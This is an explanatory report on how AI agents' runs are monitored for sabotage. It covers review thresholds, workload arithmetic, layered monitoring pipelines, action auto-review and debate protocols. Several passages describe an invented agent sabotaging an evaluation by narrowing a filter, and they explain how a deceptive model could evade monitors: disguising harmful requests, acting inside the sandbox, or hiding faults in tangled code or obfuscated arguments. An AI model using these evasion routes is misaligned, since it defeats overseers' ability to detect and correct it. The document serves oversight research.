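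OpenAI prefers recall for checks used in training, where an over-sensitive check does less damage because no person has to read each finding. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that one verifier used for both jobs could fail at both. For example, a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check might write overly cautious code, which would frustrate its users.

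Rare, severe sabotage doesn't fit either setting well. People have to read the findings, as in deployed review, but missing sabotage can do far more harm than missing an ordinary bug. Under the formula, a finding with a 1 in 4,000 chance of being right would be worth showing. But if a monitor showed everything above that level, reviewers could face thousands of false findings for each real one, and they would soon stop checking carefully. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each finding separately.

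If reading time is limited, it makes more sense to rank findings by the expected saving for each minute of checking:

priority = P(correct) × cost saved / time needed to check

With the figures in the table, a finding with a 1% chance of exposing a sabotaged evaluation has a priority of 0.01 × 60,000 / 5 = 120. A finding with a 50% chance of exposing an ordinary bug has a priority of 0.5 × 120 / 5 = 12. The reviewer should check the possible sabotage first, although it is 50 times less likely to be real.

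OpenAI's preference for precision therefore seems right for comments that go to every programmer, but wrong as the only setting for a team worried about sabotage. The team could send precise comments to programmers and a longer, ranked list to a few reviewers who expect mostly false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. That would be especially mistaken with an automated reviewer tuned for precision, because it omits weaker suspicions.

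### The time needed to check 10,000 runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 contain sabotage. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 8 of the sabotaged runs and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only 8 of its about 108 flags are right.

If a full reading takes an hour and always reveals any sabotage, reviewers need 108 hours to read the 108 flagged runs and find all 8 sabotaged ones. If the monitor also marks one step in each flagged run, and reviewers spend five minutes checking only that step, they finish in 9 hours. But if the mark is right in only half of the sabotaged runs, they find 4 and wrongly clear the other 4.

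The better method depends on how much time the company has. In 9 hours, reviewers could read 9 of the 108 flagged runs in full and find 0.7 sabotaged runs on average, or they could check the marks and find 4. In 108 hours, they could read every flagged run and find 8, twice as many as by checking marks. Lowering the monitor's threshold wouldn't close this gap, because even if the monitor flagged all 10 sabotaged runs, reviewers using marks that are right half the time would find only 5.

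Both time estimates are probably too low. If one mark in ten takes an hour to settle, like the comments Trębacz described, checking the marks takes about 19 hours instead of 9. An hour is also too short to read a long transcript. One with 500,000 tokens contains roughly 375,000 words, which would take about 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A "full reading" of it in an hour would be skimming, and reviewers would miss some of the sabotage.

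The most serious mistake in the example is clearing a run because its marked step was harmless. Checking that step rules out only one explanation for the flag. Reviewers could record such a run as unconfirmed and return to it if they have time or if new evidence appears.

### Flagging the run, ranking places and reading on

A two-stage design can catch some of the runs that a single mark would miss. The monitor first judges the whole run. If it flags the run, it ranks several places that might contain the fault and quotes the evidence for each. Reviewers check those places, and if they find nothing in a high-stakes run, they read the rest of it.

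Suppose the monitor ranks five places in each flagged run, and at least one of them shows the sabotage in 75% of the sabotaged runs. At five minutes per place, reviewers need 45 hours to check all 108 flagged runs, and they find 6 of the 8 sabotaged ones. Suppose also that 20 of the flagged runs are high-stakes because they affect evaluations, training data or security, and that 4 of these are sabotaged. Reviewers find 3 of those 4 by checking the ranked places. They then spend 17 hours reading the other 17 high-stakes runs in full and find the fourth.

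| Method | Hours | Sabotaged runs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Check one marked step | 9 | 4 |
| Check five ranked places | 45 | 6 |
| Check five places, then read high-stakes runs in full | 62 | 7 |
| Read every flagged run in full | 108 | 8 |

The two-stage design finds 7 of the 10 sabotaged runs in 57% of the time full reading takes. The one flagged case it misses is in a lower-stakes run. But the advantage depends on how much the extra places raise the success rate. On ordinary bugs, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 42% with one comment to 72% with five. On sabotaged research code, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose only from 42% to 53% when it could propose five fixes instead of one. If four extra places raised the success rate in the example from 50% to 60%, reviewers would spend another 36 hours to find, on average, 0.8 more sabotaged runs. It would then be better to read the high-stakes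 runs straight away.

The second stage also needs information that the monitor didn't have. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied agents that held a secret while another agent pressed them to reveal it. A probe read the agent's activations before each output and tried to predict a leak. At a strict threshold, where about one in twenty runs without a leak would trigger an alarm, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaking runs. Requiring agreement from a second detector that read the same input did not help, and the best such pair caught 9. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a check on the drafted reply. In the invented case, the old pipeline's score would provide such information.

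Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind that the company has used on its own agents. In April 2026, one monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A second stage removed 95% of those flags and summarized the rest to highlight the most concerning actions. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic hid five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the system brought four of them to the researchers' attention. That is encouraging, but with five transcripts, the true detection rate could be from about 28% to 99%.

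The system also missed two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor correctly flagged the specific exchanges where this happened, but the later stage, which decided what mattered most, did not pass them on, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic regularly changed the filters in this later stage without measuring how the changes affected recall.

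If a monitor, a filter and a human reviewer each catch 80% of the sabotage that reaches them, and their errors are independent, the reviewer confirms only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of all the sabotage. Reporting recall for the first monitor alone can make the whole system look much better than it is. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* therefore recommends that companies report what share of planted attacks reaches a human reviewer, and what share of those the reviewer escalates.

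Human review is the least tested stage. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test in which a company planted faults to measure how often its reviewers caught them. They propose running such tests regularly, and compare them to airport security, where officials project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. To compare kinds of flag the same way, a company could give some reviewers a verdict on the whole run, others one marked step, and others five ranked places, then count how many planted faults each group finds in an hour.

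### Matching the flag to its use

Reading a run afterwards is too slow to stop an action. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took another 2.5 hours. To prevent harm that can't be undone, a monitor has to judge the action before the agent takes it.

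*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews individual actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The agent can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and networks. Before it acts outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

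This kind of check rarely interrupts people, and the refusal applies to one action. But OpenAI warns that the check does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox. In the invented case, the edit at step 61 would probably happen inside the sandbox, so the reviewing agent would never see it. The merge at step 150 might need approval, but it would look like the work the team had requested.

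The right threshold for an action also depends on what the alarm does. Raghav's main test set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs. At that threshold, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. If each alarm only sent one call to a reviewer, the workload might be acceptable. But if each alarm stopped the agent, the probe would have interrupted 59% of the runs in which the agent never leaked anything. A stricter threshold would have interrupted only about 5% of those runs, but it caught 26% of the runs that leaked. Raghav therefore suggests using a lenient threshold to request a review and a strict one to stop the agent.

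| Use | What to flag | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | The proposed action | Strict if an alarm stops the agent, lenient if it only requests a review | Harm may look routine or happen where the monitor does not check |
| Investigating a run | The run, then several ranked places with evidence | Lenient, with the most valuable checks first | None of the places may contain the fault |
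| Training | Individual steps | Lenient, because no person reads every flag | Labels may be wrong, and an agent may learn to avoid marks |
| Auditing finished work | The whole project, with suspect places and missing checks listed | Lenient for high-stakes work, followed by a full reading | Honest flaws take up much of the reading time |

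## When a flaw is known to exist but cannot be located

People can be certain that a piece of work contains a flaw and still have no feasible way to find it. The review methods described so far assume otherwise, that someone who reads for long enough will find the flaw. The clearest results on this problem come from research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly.

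### Debate as a search for the flaw

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model makes a claim and breaks it into parts that together imply it. A second model picks the part it disputes, the first model breaks that part down, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. If every claim has ten parts and there are four rounds of splitting, the full argument has 10,000 parts at the lowest level, but the judge checks only one.

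*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate about a large pull request. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a library call, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version. A person can check that claim quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

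Debate therefore depends on the second model's ability to locate the flaw. If it picks a sound part in any round, the judge will see nothing wrong, just as a halving search of a log fails after one wrong decision. The original proposal included a proof that debate can settle a very large class of problems, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which can always find the false part.

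### Arguments with an error that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, judged by people who knew less physics than the debaters. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

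They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two assertions:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. But nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

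An honest argument can look almost the same. It may also have 1,024 parts that must all be true, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them is probably wrong without saying which. If the judge checks 50 parts at random, all 50 will be true in the honest argument, but there is a 95% chance that all 50 will also be true in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose it if it were false. This requires the argument either to have few parts or to fail only when many of them are false. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors in the physics arguments, so some of those arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

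### A composite number with no known factor

The standard example is testing whether a number is prime. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. A refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly identifies composite numbers even if they have hundreds of digits.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 here, so two assertions are enough:

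- 91 has no factor from 2 to 5.
- 91 has no factor from 6 to 9.

The second claim is false because 91 = 7 × 13. The honest debater disputes it, and the dishonest one splits it into "6 to 7" and "8 to 9". Soon the judge only has to divide 91 by 7.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an example, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Its smaller factor could be anywhere up to about 10³⁰⁸. Repeatedly halving that range leaves a single number after about 1,000 rounds, but the honest debater has to choose the right half every time. If it guesses, its chance of finding the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. A debater that could reliably choose the right half could factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

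A primality test can't guide a binary search for a number's factors the way tests guide Git's bisect command, because it checks the whole number and doesn't show whether a given half of the range contains a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. They saw nothing in the physics arguments that would let the honest debater make a similar point.

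### Giving probabilities instead of a location

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is prover-estimator debate, in which the second model no longer has to name the false part:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each part, which can depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
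4. The prover picks one part, and the process repeats with that part as the claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

In the RSA-2048 case, the estimator can run a primality test and assign a probability of 0% to the claim that the number is prime. When the prover splits the range of possible factors in two, the estimator might assign a 50% chance that the first half is empty and a 0% chance that the second half is empty if the first is. The chance that both are empty is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the estimates are consistent even though the estimator hasn't located a factor.

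The rewards punish inconsistent answers. In each round before the last,

prover's reward = weight × direction × (result − earlier estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". To get the result, the protocol uses the estimator's probabilities to randomly decide which parts count as true. The result is 1 if the claim would then hold and 0 if not. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

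Suppose the estimator carelessly gives each half of the range a 50% chance of being empty, independently of the other. Both halves then come out empty 25% of the time, although the earlier estimate was 0%. A prover that said "too low" earns 0.25 times the weight on average. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the random result.

Later rounds carry more weight, which protects an honest prover from a lying estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a 10% probability, it can stay consistent only by also giving low probabilities to true parts of that claim. Eventually it must contradict itself or be checked by the judge, and the honest prover then wins more than it has lost in all the earlier rounds.

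A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument gets almost no reward. If one of 1,000 parts is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each part a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. The prover also misses a small initial reward, which it gets only if a random draw based on the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

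### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of times the models split a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. Then, with *c* = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹:

- An honest prover that can answer every part of a sufficiently stable argument earns at least *c* on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward to at most *c* × (share of questions it answers correctly), plus a small error.

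A prover that lies on 20% of questions therefore has an expected reward of at most about 0.8*c* against a good estimator. Training with this reward should favour honesty, even if nobody locates the flaws in the prover's dishonest arguments.

The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the verdict on any one suspicious pull request may still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's size grows roughly as 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for 5 parts but about 10¹⁸ for 20, so the prover has to use few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using a procedure that needs the correct answers, so training still has to find one.

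### Arguments that depend on every part

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only limited errors in the whole. If each part's probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the whole claim must change by at most ρε. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. The table adds the invented code change for comparison.

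| Argument | False parts needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one random check finds a false part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 4 | About 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 600 changed lines are harmless | 1 | 600 | 1 in 600 |

In the first row, the reviewer checks papers only from the 66 that supposedly support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those papers must be wrong.

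Li and colleagues turn this into a simpler debate. If the second model shows that an argument is too sensitive, the first model loses. Otherwise, the second model picks a part at random, favoring parts that matter more. A false claim then loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, and this holds for every question, not just on average. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. With 99 parts in each split, the full argument would have 970,299 smallest parts.

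They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it learns about the parts only by asking for judgements on them. In the invented code change, finding the one bad line with 95% probability would take about 1,800 independent random checks, so reading all 600 lines once would be less work. Real reviewers have clues about where to look, such as the instruction and the jump in the score. But debate performs worst on work in which an agent does one harmful thing among hundreds of legitimate ones.

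In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes objected to its stability condition. The condition originally required the error in the whole to be smaller than the largest error in any part, which rules out any argument in which errors add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised proof lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but a large ρ makes the reward for honesty tiny. Barnes also pointed out that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples.

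Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply in effect that an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest prover can't gain from one. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. For example, scientists who combine the results of many studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This defence works well for scientific evidence but poorly for code, where a single line can decide whether the program is safe.

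A prover can make an argument more stable by offering several independent pieces of evidence for each part and taking a majority vote. The safety guarantee then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. In the invented case, if the agent that narrowed the filter wrote ten tests, all ten could share that agent's mistaken idea of which cases to count.

The result also assumes that the estimator knows what the prover knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving answered that the models are supposed to be the same or similar, and that the result won't hold if the prover is much stronger. A saboteur usually knows which line it altered, so a weaker monitor without access to its reasoning would not meet this condition. The human judgements at the end must also be sound, because a prover can steer the debate towards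 kinds of claim that people consistently misjudge.

### A first attempt at training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small Llama models as both prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. The training had little effect. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed and mostly earned negative rewards. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

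Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and say that model size is not the only cause. Their evidence is weak. In their sample debate, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% throughout. Models this limited can hardly test the incentives. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the correct answers instead of on the game's reward, kept the debates short, and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that prover-estimator debate is hard to train with small models, but not whether it can cope with obfuscation.

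### How far the limit applies to transcripts and code

A fault in a transcript is much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The invented run has only 156 steps, and someone can read each one, rerun it or undo its effect. A difference between the old and new pipelines' scores shows only that a fault exists, just as the primality test shows only that RSA-2048 has factors. But the team can also test parts of the code change separately, which makes the search feasible.

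The limit matters more when nobody can check the parts separately. The claim "this function is correct for every input" covers too many inputs to test one by one. A research conclusion may depend on hundreds of choices that each look reasonable, or on an experiment that nobody ran. A failed replication can then show that something is wrong without showing what. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant Python function. It probably contains many bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. An agent could therefore hide a fault from everyone, including itself, by writing tangled code.

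### What to do without a location

An overseer can reject work without locating the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its research. Under this plan, the debate returns no answer to a question that has no stable argument. This avoids false answers, but the system is of little use if it often returns none. The plan also tolerates a small share of bad answers, so it suits work where no single answer can do great harm. It would not be enough for one edit to a safety evaluation that decides whether a company releases a model.

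If the two pipelines' scores differ, the team should not merge the change until someone has explained why. A critic's remark that "there is probably a mistake somewhere" is a much weaker reason to refuse, because a critic can say the same about any long piece of honest work. Rejecting all work that draws this remark would block most complex projects.

In those cases, the overseer can ask for the same work in a form that is easier to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, for the mathematical parts of an argument, and using debate for the rest. For software, they suggest asking for enough tests that confidence in the code doesn't depend on any one of them. The author could also write out the full justification for every piece of code. A model can then check all of it, as Barnes and Christiano point out, but the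 amount of checking grows with the length of the argument, which debate was supposed to avoid.

The team in the invented case could ask the agent to resubmit the speed-up as a series of small changes, each of which must leave the score of every test case unchanged. The team should write the check that compares scores itself, because the agent's own tests might skip the same cases as its filter. A legitimate speed-up would pass, though with some extra work. The narrowed filter would fail at the change that introduced it, which would show the team where the flaw is.
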